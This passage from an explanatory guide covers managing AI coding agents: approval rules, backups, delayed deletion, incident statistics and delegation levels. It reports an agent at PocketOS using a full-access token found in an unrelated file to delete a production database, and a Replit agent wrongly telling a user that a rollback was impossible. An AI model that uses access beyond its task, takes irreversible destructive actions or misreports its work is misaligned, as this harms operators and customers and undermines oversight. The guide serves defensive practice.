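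Extra approval also takes time that reviewers may not have. A second careful reading of 20 risky changes a week would take ten of the 25 hours that the online shop's engineers can spare for review. Amazon introduced its reset after cutting roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October and 16,000 in January. The Indian Express reported that Amazon engineers said they were handling more incidents that needed a rapid response, while the company denied that the cuts had led to more disruption. It is unclear how many of those jobs belonged to people who reviewed code.

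An approval step may also lead engineers to release less often and put more into each release. If an online shop releases ten changes together and orders then fall, someone has to work out which change caused the drop, and rolling back the release removes nine good changes along with the bad one. A team that adds an approval step should therefore monitor the size of its releases as well as their number.

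Approval requirements can also prolong an outage. An engineer who wants to return to a version that worked an hour ago should not need two colleagues to approve it first, at least when the rollback does not change any data. The organisation could let the on-call engineer roll back immediately and have someone review the decision afterwards.

### AI-assisted changes or all risky changes

Wharton recommends senior review for AI-assisted or AI-suggested changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customers. Including AI-suggested changes is sensible because the AI-related incident at Amazon involved no AI-written code, so a rule covering only AI-written code would not have applied.

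But if Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI tools, even the wider rule would not have covered the larger outage, on 5 March, which accounted for 98% of the orders lost on the two days. A rule for all changes to critical systems would have applied to both outages, although it would still have needed enforcement.

A rule based on AI use also becomes less selective as AI use spreads. At the business software company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by April 2026. Under such a rule, senior engineers there would have had to approve corrections to help pages, while the other 10% of changes, perhaps including some to payments, would have gone through without their approval. Engineers would also have a reason not to mention that they had asked a tool for advice, which would be hard to prove.

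It is reasonable to ask for more evidence when an agent did the work, such as the source of its advice or a demonstration of the rollback. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, told Rogelberg that AI tools can produce more code faster while disrupting how companies write, check and deploy it. An engineer may also understand an agent's change less well than her own, and so be slower to see what it could break. But a hand-written change to the checkout still needs careful review. What a change can affect is a better basis for deciding who must approve it than who wrote it, and the shop can set those approval rules before anyone writes the code.

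### After the 90 days

If the reset began around the 10 March meeting, it would have ended in early June. There appears to be no public account of whether Amazon extended it, made it permanent or let it lapse, or of how many faults it caught.

In April Amazon's retail division adopted six principles for engineering with AI, according to Mint's *Amazon tells its engineers to avoid the 'bleeding edge'*, which cites Business Insider. One commits the division to giving up some performance and cost savings so that people can still understand and trace what its systems do. In June Brandwine argued for automated permission rules rather than constant human approval. The two positions are compatible, but neither shows what happened to the two-reviewer requirement.

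A spring with few incidents would not have proved that the reset worked, just as 200 clean deployments do not prove that an agent is safe. Companies also tend to introduce such policies after an unusually bad run, when some improvement is likely anyway.

Amazon could learn more by counting events that happen every week: changes that reached production without a recorded approval, changes that the second reviewer stopped after the first had approved them, and releases that halted while they were still limited to a small share of customers.

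## Recovering from actions that cannot simply be reverted

Rolling back an online shop's software does not undo what the newer version did while it was running. Suppose an agent deploys a change that treats some paid orders as abandoned. In 20 minutes, the new version deletes 100 orders, emails the customers that their orders were cancelled, and refunds their money. An engineer can restore the old version in a minute, but that does not bring back the orders, recall the emails, or recover the refunded money.

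The shop has to restore the deleted orders from a backup. It can't unsend the emails, so it can only send corrections, and some customers will already have bought elsewhere. It has to charge customers again to reverse their refunds, which they may refuse. Software engineers call corrections and new charges like these compensating actions, because they offset the original action without erasing it. The shop also needs a reliable list of the people it emailed and refunded, which it may not have if the fault deleted those records too.

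### How much data, and how long

An organisation can decide in advance how much recent data it is prepared to lose, expressed as the time since the last usable copy (the recovery point), and how long restoration may take (the recovery time).

The shop takes about seven orders a minute and backs up its database every night at 2 a.m. If an agent deletes the order records at 2 p.m. and engineers need three hours to restore them, the shop loses 12 hours of records, or about 5,000 orders. It also misses about 1,260 new orders while it is closed. Losing the records is probably worse, because 5,000 people have paid and the shop no longer knows what to send them. Hourly backups would limit the lost records to 420 orders, but the shop would still be closed for three hours.

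Many companies also keep a live second copy of a database in case a machine fails. This copy offers little protection against an agent's mistakes, because it repeats every change to the original, including deletions, within seconds.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

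The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for a token for Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full access to the account. The agent used it to send Railway's API a single request to delete a volume, a unit of storage much like a disk. Railway's system deleted the volume without requiring confirmation.

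The volume held the production database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups with it, so they were deleted too. The newest backup PocketOS had elsewhere was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records.

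### When the data came back

Crane posted that the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and the AI Incident Database and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* both date it to 24 April. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists it under 27 April, which is probably when the press coverage reached the monitor.

The same entry, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both describe a 30-hour outage. That figure seems to come from a misreading of Crane, who wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps, so the full outage was probably shorter than 30 hours,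 though the gaps lasted longer.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, recovered the data on Sunday evening, within an hour of stepping in, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates Crane's announcement that the data was back to Monday 27 April. A time zone difference could explain the extra day.

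The Deep Dive also claims a three-month gap remained after the recovery, but Railway says the customer has all its data. Crane had described a three-month gap on Saturday, before Railway had recovered anything, so the article has probably combined an old fact with a new one. Crane mentioned no remaining gap when he announced the recovery. He may still have had work to do, because the recovered database would have stopped at Friday afternoon and any bookings made over the weekend would have been in the other copy.

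### Whose fault it was

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and Crane had added his own safety rules to the project, but the agent still sent the request. He considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they affect every customer with production data there. One request could destroy a volume, and Railway stored backups alongside the original data.

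Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the API deleted the volume at once. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older API route that the agent used did not. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, though Railway's setup process did not make clear which to choose. Crane objects that no token could be limited to particular operations. Both may be right, since the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited to certain projects, and he mentions no limit on what they can do there.

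Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement when The Deep Dive and Tom's Hardware published their reports.

PocketOS bears some of the responsibility too. Crane rightly argues that real backups should be stored where the same accident cannot destroy them, but PocketOS had not made such a copy itself for three months. Railway's documentation, which he quotes, warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". He reasonably calls it misleading to sell Railway's copies as backups, since few customers would expect a backup to be deleted along with the original. Still, PocketOS's customers cannot operate without its database, so it should have checked where the backups were.

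Railway did have another copy. Abdelwahab says it keeps "disaster backups" at a separate site for every customer, even those who have not set up their own. Crane evidently didn't know this, and for more than a day Railway could not tell him whether a recovery was possible. Such a copy can rescue a company, but the company cannot plan around it without knowing how old it will be or how long the provider will take to restore it. Crane's demand that providers publish their recovery times is therefore one of his more useful suggestions.

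Two Hacker News users, ad_hockey and alecco, were sceptical of Crane's post. Alecco could find no trace of PocketOS on Google and suspected that Crane had written the post to provoke people. Railway quotes the same deletion command in its own account and confirms that a customer lost a database, which removes most of the grounds for that suspicion.

### The "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane called this a confession and "the agent on the record", and much of the press coverage repeated this description.

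The reply, like the Replit agent's claim that it had "panicked", is generated text and poor evidence of why the agent sent the request. By then the model's input included the safety rules, the deletion and an angry user's question, so it was likely to produce an apology that went through the rules one by one, whatever had led to the command. Futurism warned that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. Abdelwahab's statement that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" has a similar weakness, because Railway's records can show which request arrived but not why the agent sent it.

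Some of the reply can be checked. The agent said it had not read Railway's documentation, and a log of its actions would show whether it had. What it wrote before sending the request would also be better evidence than anything it wrote afterwards, though not conclusive.

One of the rules the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the program that records changes to code, unless the user asks for them. A request to delete a Railway volume is not a git command, so even software that enforced this rule exactly as written would have allowed it.

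### The missing television season

In October 2026 the Swedish production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on TV4 on 22 November. It is disputed whether an AI agent was involved.

The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported on 14 October that Mastiff had given an agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted everything. According to Örn's (2026) summary of the story in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, hundreds of days of work were gone. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

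TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that this was not an "AI agent that acted independently", and that most production companies use AI. At about three that afternoon, the channel blamed the "human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI", after its investigation, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

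Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, points out that these statements do not rule out AI involvement. "Human factor" could describe a person who deleted the wrong folder, or one who gave an agent too much access, much as Amazon blamed "user error" when Kiro deleted an environment. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported more firmly that TV4 had found human error and no AI involvement.

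TV4's account deserves more weight than an anonymous claim because it comes from a named executive and an investigation. But the channel has published no details, and nobody has said publicly what task an agent might have had on that server. Unless better evidence appears, the case should not count as an agent failure or go into any estimate of how often agents delete things.

The incident is still good evidence about backups. Lindqvist said the big problem was that Mastiff's backup had not worked. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but the recovery point is in effect the end of filming, so all the editing since then is lost. The premiere has moved to 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that RAID, a way of spreading data across several drives, can protect against a failed drive but not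 against an accidental deletion. The kind of backup Mastiff had is not known.

### Which safeguards would have helped

A destructive command usually finishes before anyone can stop it. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* mentions a case in which Claude Code deleted nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds. An organisation therefore has to block such commands beforehand or be able to undo their effects.

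| Safeguard | PocketOS | *The Challenge Sverige* |
|---|---|---|
| Daily backup that the agent's credentials cannot reach | Would have cut the loss from three months to a day at most | Would have saved nearly all of the edit |
| Delayed deletion | Would have let Crane undo it, as he noticed within minutes | Probably, if someone noticed in time |
| Dry run | Only if a person had to read the result first | Unclear, as nobody has published how the deletion happened |
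| Confirmation outside the agent's control | Probably would have stopped it, as nobody had asked for a deletion | Perhaps not, if a person meant to delete the files |
| Rehearsed restore | Would have shown that the newest separate copy was badly out of date | Probably would have exposed the faulty backup, unless it failed only at the end |

The first safeguard is the only one that would clearly have helped in both cases, and it works no matter who or what deletes the data. At the online shop, the nightly backup should go to an account with a different provider. The backup program's credential should let it add new copies but not delete or overwrite old ones, and no credential for that account should be on a machine where an agent works. The PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file, so leaving the backup credential out of the agent's own settings is not enough.

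The shop should keep several weeks of backups. If an agent corrupts the order records on Monday and nobody notices until Thursday, the three latest backups will contain the corrupted records. The shop would have to restore all of Sunday night's backup or use it to repair only the damaged records.

### Delaying deletion

With delayed deletion, the system hides the data or marks it for removal, but destroys it only after a delay. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab describes Railway's version, which calculates when the deletion is due and marks the volume accordingly. The customer can cancel until then. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

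Until then, whether the deletion could be reversed had depended on the route used to perform it. A team that lists the irreversible actions its agent must ask permission to perform should therefore test every route the agent could use.

A delay protects data only if someone notices the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes the shop's sales archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody tries to open it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed and a 48-hour delay has run out. The system can reduce this risk by messaging the owner as soon as it schedules a deletion. Data that people rarely open needs a longer delay, and the main added cost is storage.

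The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or empty the bin early. Delayed deletion also does not help when an agent overwrites data instead of deleting it. If the agent sets every price in the shop to zero, nothing is deleted for the system to hold back, so the shop needs a backup or a history of earlier values.

### Dry runs and confirmations

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Before the shop's agent deletes old test orders, a dry run might list 214 orders, all with test email addresses. If it lists 1.2 million, an engineer can see that something is wrong.

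Railway's staged changes feature similarly collects proposed changes to a project and shows the user the differences before anything takes effect. The PocketOS agent never encountered it because it sent its request straight to the API. A dry run is a real safeguard only if it is compulsory on every route. The approval should also apply to the exact 214 orders on the list, not to the command that produced it, since the same command might match many more orders an hour later.

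Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a reply to a text message or an email. Ad_hockey objected that an API has nowhere to type "DELETE", and that the check belongs in the program a person uses to send the request. That was reasonable when people chose the program, but an agent can write its own request, as this one did, and bypass the usual program's checks.

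A request to confirm a deletion has to reach a person through a channel that the agent cannot use. If the service only requires a second request, the agent can send that too, and an agent that can read the engineer's email could confirm its own deletion. At PocketOS, the question "Delete the live customer database, last used four seconds ago?" would probably have stopped the deletion, but a message giving only the volume's number might not have.

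This would be a nuisance for companies whose automated systems delete temporary volumes all day, and people would probably approve frequent messages as readily as they approve other prompts. A service could ask for approval only when a volume is in use or has existed for more than a few days, and rely on delayed deletion for the rest. Abdelwahab says Railway's approach is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", which suits automated systems better because nobody has to answer a message.

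Railway also wants agents to connect through a server it built for them, which issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Short-lived tokens would leave fewer powerful credentials in files, but an agent can still use an approved tool on the wrong volume or bypass the server with an old token it finds.

### Rehearsing the restore

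A backup program can report success every night while saving an empty file, or leave out a database that someone added last month. The only way to know whether a backup works is to restore it. Once a month, an engineer at the shop could load the latest copy onto a separate machine, check that it contains the orders from just before the backup, and time the whole job. If the restore takes seven hours and the shop has promised three, it is better to find out before an emergency. The rehearsal also teaches engineers what they can recover, so they don't have to rely on what an agent tells them, as Lemkin did when Replit's agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible.

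A rehearsal should also cover what happens after the restore, because the database will no longer match the records held by outside services. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old copy, its newest customers were missing, but Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to clean up.

The shop would have the same trouble on a smaller scale. If it restored the 2 a.m. copy after the deletion at 2 p.m., a customer who placed an order at midnight and paid at breakfast would appear not to have paid. A program that sends reminders about late payments would email her, and an agent with permission to cancel unpaid orders might cancel hers. Engineers should therefore switch off scheduled jobs and agents before they put a restored database back into use. They can then compare the orders in the database with the payment company's records and correct the differences before switching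 anything on again.

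## Finding the cause of a failure and measuring the failure rate

Once a system is running again, the organisation has to work out why it failed. It may also want to know whether its agents are making failures more common. It cannot learn this from investigating a single failure, because the failure rate also depends on how many operations succeeded.

### Four questions to ask about a failure

Investigators should start with records that date from before anyone knew something was wrong. For an agent, these include its instructions, the commands it ran and their results, the credential it used, the model version and any approvals. Engineers should copy these records before a routine clean-up deletes them. The agent's later explanation of its reasons is much weaker evidence, as the Replit and PocketOS cases showed.

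The investigators can then ask whether the failure would still have happened if one thing had been different. They should consider at least four changes separately: a person doing the task instead of the agent, narrower permissions, a review of the action, and a working backup. The answers differ between Kiro's deletion of an AWS environment and the deletion of the PocketOS database.

Amazon points out that an engineer with Kiro's permissions could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show how likely an engineer would have been to do it. An engineer at PocketOS could also have searched unrelated files for a token and used it to delete a volume, but most would probably have asked a colleague about the staging credential first.

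The organisation can test the agent's half of this comparison by rebuilding the situation in an isolated copy and giving the same agent the same task 50 times. If the agent deletes the environment in three of those runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 17%. Even if it never does, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. One engineer can't repeat the task because she would remember it, so the organisation would need several engineers who had not heard about the failure.

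Narrower permissions would have stopped both deletions, whatever the agent decided. A reviewer would probably have refused the request at PocketOS, but would have helped at AWS only if the plan under review included deleting the environment. A separate daily backup would not have prevented either deletion, but it would have greatly reduced PocketOS's loss. It is unclear whether a backup would have helped AWS, because the public accounts do not explain what took 13 hours.

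### When "user error" and "AI error" are both true

A failure can have several necessary causes. The AWS environment would have survived if Kiro had chosen another method or if the engineer's role had not allowed deletion. "AI error" and "user error" are therefore both accurate, and there is no sensible way to split the blame into percentages.

The label still matters because it affects what the organisation fixes. An organisation that settles on "user error" corrects the engineer's role and perhaps retrains her, but has no reason to find out how often the agent deletes things when a less destructive method would work. If it settles on "AI error", it switches models or adds a rule to the prompt, but the next agent, or a tired engineer, can still use the same powerful credential. At PocketOS, that label could also have distracted people from the three-month-old backup.

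Labels can distort an organisation's statistics too. Suppose the online shop investigates ten failures and finds that an agent's choice contributed to six and broad permissions to eight. If the incident form allows only one cause, at least four of these contributions go unrecorded, and whoever fills in the form decides which. Amazon's claim that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools also depends on what it counted as involvement.

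After a failure, it is useful to list every change that would have prevented it or reduced the harm, then start with those that would also have prevented other failures. Narrower permissions are often among these because they limit what agents, engineers and anyone who steals a credential can do.

### What a list of incidents leaves out

The failure rate is

failure rate = failed operations ÷ operations attempted.

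A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, and a list of incidents gives only part of the first number. Suppose agents at a large company caused 29 failed deployments last year and engineers caused 21. If the agents made 10,000 deployments and the engineers 4,000, the agents had a lower failure rate (0.29% compared with 0.53%) even though they caused more failures.

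Publicity also affects which failures appear on a list. A newspaper will report that an agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, but not that another agent deployed 10,000 fixes without trouble. The OECD's incident monitor builds its entries from news articles, so it misses harm that journalists haven't covered. One entry, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), counts as an incident because its source article described actual harm. That harm includes attackers using agents to exploit software vulnerabilities, which is a different problem from a company's own agent making a mistake.

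Organisations often don't disclose whether AI was involved. Someone at Amazon removed "GenAI-assisted changes" from a briefing about its outages. AI can also be wrongly blamed. Newspapers blamed an agent for the loss of a Swedish television season, but the broadcaster denied it.

### How Cyera found 188 cases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published by the data security company Cyera, is one of the larger collections of incidents. The researchers started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an autonomous system harmed an organisation without an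 outside attacker.

The report does not give the number of relevant cases that the model wrongly discarded. If only 2% of the 6,902 rejected records were relevant, the collection would be missing 138 cases. The category totals are 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage. These add up to 218, which is neither 188 nor 344, and the report does not explain the difference.

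The cases vary widely. In one, a user complained on GitHub that Claude Code had moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, between two of the user's own trading accounts. The category for service disruption includes robotaxis that stranded their passengers. The PocketOS entry lists some data as permanently lost, although Railway says it recovered all of it.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 reported cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to companies' adoption of coding agents. If they are right, the number of operations also rose sharply, so the failure rate may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. They also believe that companies fail to report many cases. This is likely, but the failure rate would still be unknown because nobody reports most successful operations either.

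Cyera has a commercial interest in the problem, since *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series promoting Agent Guardian, its product for controlling agents. According to RIAMO's Russian news report *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The estimate assumes people would read the requests carefully, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous requests.

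The collection is still useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong. Deletion and destroyed code make up 65 of the 137 damage cases, which is a good reason to check backups first. Their true share may be lower, because people are more likely to report a wiped database than a wrong figure in a sales report.

### What surveys of companies can show

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*, the Cloud Security Alliance found that two thirds of organisations had suffered a security incident related to agents within a year. The figure is a share of organisations, so a company with one minor incident counts the same as a company with 50.

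The share of companies reporting at least one failure also depends on how much each company uses agents. If failures are independent, a company whose agents fail once per 1,000 operations and perform 1,000 operations a year has a 63% chance of at least one failure that year. A company whose agents fail once per 100,000 operations and perform 100,000 a year has the same chance. A survey result of about two thirds could therefore come from agents whose failure rates differ by a factor of 100.

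### DORA's findings on stability

Google's DORA programme uses more useful measures. As RedMonk (2025) explains, DORA's change failure rate is the share of deployments that fail, and its rework rate is the share that are unplanned and result from problems in production. Both divide by the total number of deployments, so a team does not look worse merely because it deploys more.

In 2024, DORA surveyed 3,000 people and associated every 25% increase in AI adoption with a 7.2% decrease in delivery stability, according to TechTarget. In 2025, it surveyed nearly 5,000 people and measured effects in standard deviations, so the two years' figures aren't directly comparable, but Google Cloud (2025) reported that AI adoption still had a negative relationship with stability.

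DORA also associated AI adoption with better code quality and more effective individuals (InfoQ, 2026). Google Cloud's explanation is that code can improve while delivery gets less stable if changes arrive faster than a team can review, test and release them. This fits the finding that teams benefited from AI when they had fast feedback and could change one part of a system without disturbing others.

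These are associations in what survey respondents report about their own teams. Pressure on a team might lead it both to adopt more AI and to rush its releases. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) puts adoption among respondents at 90%, so the survey mostly compares heavier users with lighter ones.

DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI includes a sample calculation in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime. InfoQ explains that this rise is an assumption drawing on the 2025 research, so it should not be quoted as a measured effect.

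### Figures from 2026

Most of the 2026 data on failures comes from companies that sell tools for software delivery. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, updated with 2026 data, has the most alarming figures. Harness (2026), Opsera (2026) and DX report mixed results.

| Source | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Faros AI, records of 22,000 developers | Incidents per pull request up 242.7%, bugs per developer up 54% | Developers and organisations produce more |
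| Harness, survey of 700 engineers and managers | Teams using AI several times a day take 7.6 hours to resolve an incident, weekly users 6.3 | 45% of very frequent users deploy at least daily, compared with 15% of weekly users |
| Opsera, data on more than 250,000 developers | 15–18% more security vulnerabilities per line than in human-written code | Fewer bugs escape testing, and more tests pass |
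| DX, second quarter of 2026 | Change failure rates more volatile, engineers less confident in changes | Code easier to maintain |

The increase that Faros AI reports would mean more than three times as many incidents per pull request. Pull requests also got 51.3% larger, so incidents relative to the amount of code rose by a factor of about 2.3. That is still a large increase, but the data have no comparison group, and a company that began to record incidents more carefully would show the same pattern as one whose code got worse.

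According to DX, many organisations' change failure rates now rise or fall by three percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. Some of that could be chance, since a team with a constant failure rate of 4% will usually see between one and eight failures in 100 deployments. But chance cannot easily explain such swings at companies with thousands of deployments.

CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies, analysed nearly 28 million runs from more than 22,000 organisations in September 2025 (CircleCI, 2026). Only 70.8% of runs on the main branch, the shared version of the code, succeeded, according to Thoughtworks, which sponsored the report. This was the lowest share in five years. Teams took an average of 72 minutes to recover from a failed run.

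*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), published in CircleCI's newsletter in October 2026, draws on more than 22 million runs from August. It reports that success on the main branch had recovered from its low and that developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. Teams were also doing more checks per run, so the improvement apparently did not come just from testing less.

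This is good evidence that AI does not make software delivery steadily worse. But a failed test run often means that a check caught a fault before customers saw it, so we can learn little about failures in production from CircleCI's figures. The business software company with the pull request target also showed no visible deterioration, since its share of reverted changes stayed flat.

### What happens to code in open-source projects

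Researchers can study public repositories without relying on a vendor's data. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It identified adopters by the Cursor configuration files in their repositories and used difference-in-differences to estimate Cursor's effect.

In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code, but the gain disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%, and both increases lasted. The number of commits and the share of duplicated code did not change significantly.

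A further analysis examined how these outcomes affected one another over time. After accounting for the amount of code added, adopting Cursor still increased complexity but no longer had a significant effect on warnings, so the extra warnings may have come mostly from there being more code. Projects that accumulated warnings and complexity later added code more slowly.

Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, so the results may not hold for current agents. At least half had three or fewer contributors. A configuration file doesn't show how much anyone used Cursor, and the comparison projects may have used other AI tools. The study measures how hard code is to maintain, and many warnings never lead to a failure.

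Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed individual faults instead. They found 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories that were marked as made with one of five AI assistants. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit to see which issues the commit added or removed, then checked whether the added issues were still in the latest version.

About 9% of the commits added at least one issue. Of the 484,366 issues, 89.3% were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. An error that could make the program fail appeared in 0.5% of the commits, and a possible security problem in 1.7%. One of the errors, an undefined variable in the popular tool Firecrawl, stayed in the code for 42 days.

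The assistants also cleaned up existing code. They removed 439,817 code smells and added 432,748, a small net improvement. But they added more errors than they removed, and about 1.5 security issues for every one they removed.

Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they could track remained in the latest version. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months. If maintainers kept removing issues at a steady pace, a much smaller share of the old ones should remain. Perhaps maintainers remove most issues early and leave the rest, although the older commits also came from earlier models and may differ in other ways.

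The 22.7% figure is a share of issues, most of them code smells, and not a failure rate. About 14% of the issues in a manually checked sample were not real. The study doesn't compare AI-written code with human-written code, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. It cites earlier research in which smells in human-written code also lingered for a long time, so the figure for human-written code could be lower, similar or higher.

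Neither study measures production failures. To find out whether agents cause more of them, researchers would need to follow similar organisations, or similar operations within one organisation, with and without agents, and count failures the same way in both groups.

### What an organisation should record

An organisation can collect much better data about its own agents than any outsider can.

| Record | For which operations | Why |
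|---|---|---|
| Operations attempted, by type | All | To calculate a rate |
| AI involvement: none, advice, writing code or taking the action | All | To compare agents with people |
| Permissions used, and any wider ones available | All | To find access that can be removed |
| Checks skipped | All | To see whether failures are more common without them |
| Time from the start of the fault to its detection | Failures and near misses | To judge the monitoring |
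| Time from detection to recovery | Failures | To judge rollbacks and restores |

The organisation needs the first four for successful operations as well as failures. Finding that 30% of failed changes skipped review means little if 30% of all changes did. Recording AI involvement only after a failure causes the same problem, and investigators looking for an agent's mistake may find one more easily. The toolchain should record as much of this as possible automatically, because engineers who expect blame may leave things out.

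The type of operation matters because agents often get the easier work. Splitting the large company's deployments by risk could reverse the earlier result.

| Deployments | Agents' failures | Engineers' failures |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9 of 9,000 (0.1%) | 1 of 2,000 (0.05%) |
| Risky | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 20 of 2,000 (1%) |
| All | 29 of 10,000 (0.29%) | 21 of 4,000 (0.53%) |

The agents fail twice as often on both types of work but have a lower overall failure rate because 90% of their deployments are routine. A manager who saw only the bottom row might give them more of the risky deployments.

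The organisation should also define a failure before it starts counting them. The shop might include any change that needs a rollback, an urgent repair or a correction to customers' data. An overcharge of a penny would then count even though the website never went down. If customers report it after three weeks and an engineer fixes it in five minutes, the shop should record both times, because the repair time alone doesn't show how long the fault went unnoticed.

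Slow detection seems to be common. In a survey by the research firm EMA and the security vendor Cequence, 55% of organisations needed hours and manual steps to respond when an agent exceeded its intended scope. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that only 32% could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes. About 4% first learned of the problem from a customer or an outside partner.

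Small organisations will struggle to measure a change in their failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, the shop would need about 8,000 changes from before it adopted agents and 8,000 from afterwards. At 84 changes a week, collecting the second group alone would take nearly two years, and the agent would probably have changed several times by then.

Near misses can provide evidence sooner. In the same survey, 29% of organisations had an agent exceed its scope with measurable harm, and another 36% caught one before it did damage. If a permission check stops the shop's agent from deleting a table, the shop should record the attempt and investigate it as it would a real deletion. It should also record how many operations the check examined, since blocked attempts may rise only because the agent is doing more work.

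## Deciding how much to delegate

An organisation should decide separately for each operation how much authority to give an agent, because an agent that is reliable enough to restart a server may be far too unreliable to change a customer database. For each operation, the organisation needs to know how much harm a failure would do, how often the agent fails, and how many of its mistakes people would catch.

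### Rating each operation

The organisation starts by listing the operations an agent could perform. It then rates each one by how easily people can reverse it, how much a mistake could affect, and how soon someone would notice. Each operation should be narrow enough for one rating to fit all of it. "Deploy code" is too broad, because it covers changes to both a help page and a payment rule.

These ratings set the most authority the agent should ever have. An agent that may only suggest describes an action, and a person carries it out. An agent that may act after approval carries out the action once a person agrees. An agent that may act and report goes ahead without approval, and a person reads about each action soon afterwards. When an agent acts alone, nobody looks at individual actions, though the team should still check samples and totals.

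The online shop's list might look like this, with purely illustrative ratings.

| Operation | Can people reverse it? | Blast radius | When would someone notice a mistake? | Highest level allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a help page | Yes, in a minute | Readers of one page | Within days, with little harm | Act alone |
| Rebuild the staging copy | Yes, by rebuilding it again | A few engineers | Within an hour | Act and report |
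| Restart a failing server | Yes, after a short interruption | Customers on that server | Within minutes | Act and report |
| Change a discount | The setting, but not every order | Every customer | Perhaps after days | Act after approval |
| Change the structure of the live database | Only from a backup, if data is lost | Every customer | After minutes or weeks | Act after approval |
| Delete customer records | Only from a backup | Up to every customer | Perhaps after weeks | Suggest |

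Letting an agent act and then report is suitable only if someone would notice a mistake in time to undo it. It works for a server restart, because monitoring soon shows whether the server is healthy. It would be a poor choice for setting discounts, because a mistake would give every customer the wrong price at once and the report might look normal.

Ratings can improve without any change in the agent. A tested backup that the agent cannot reach makes a deletion easier to reverse, and a staged release reduces the blast radius of new code. Such changes may let the shop delegate more than waiting for a better model would.

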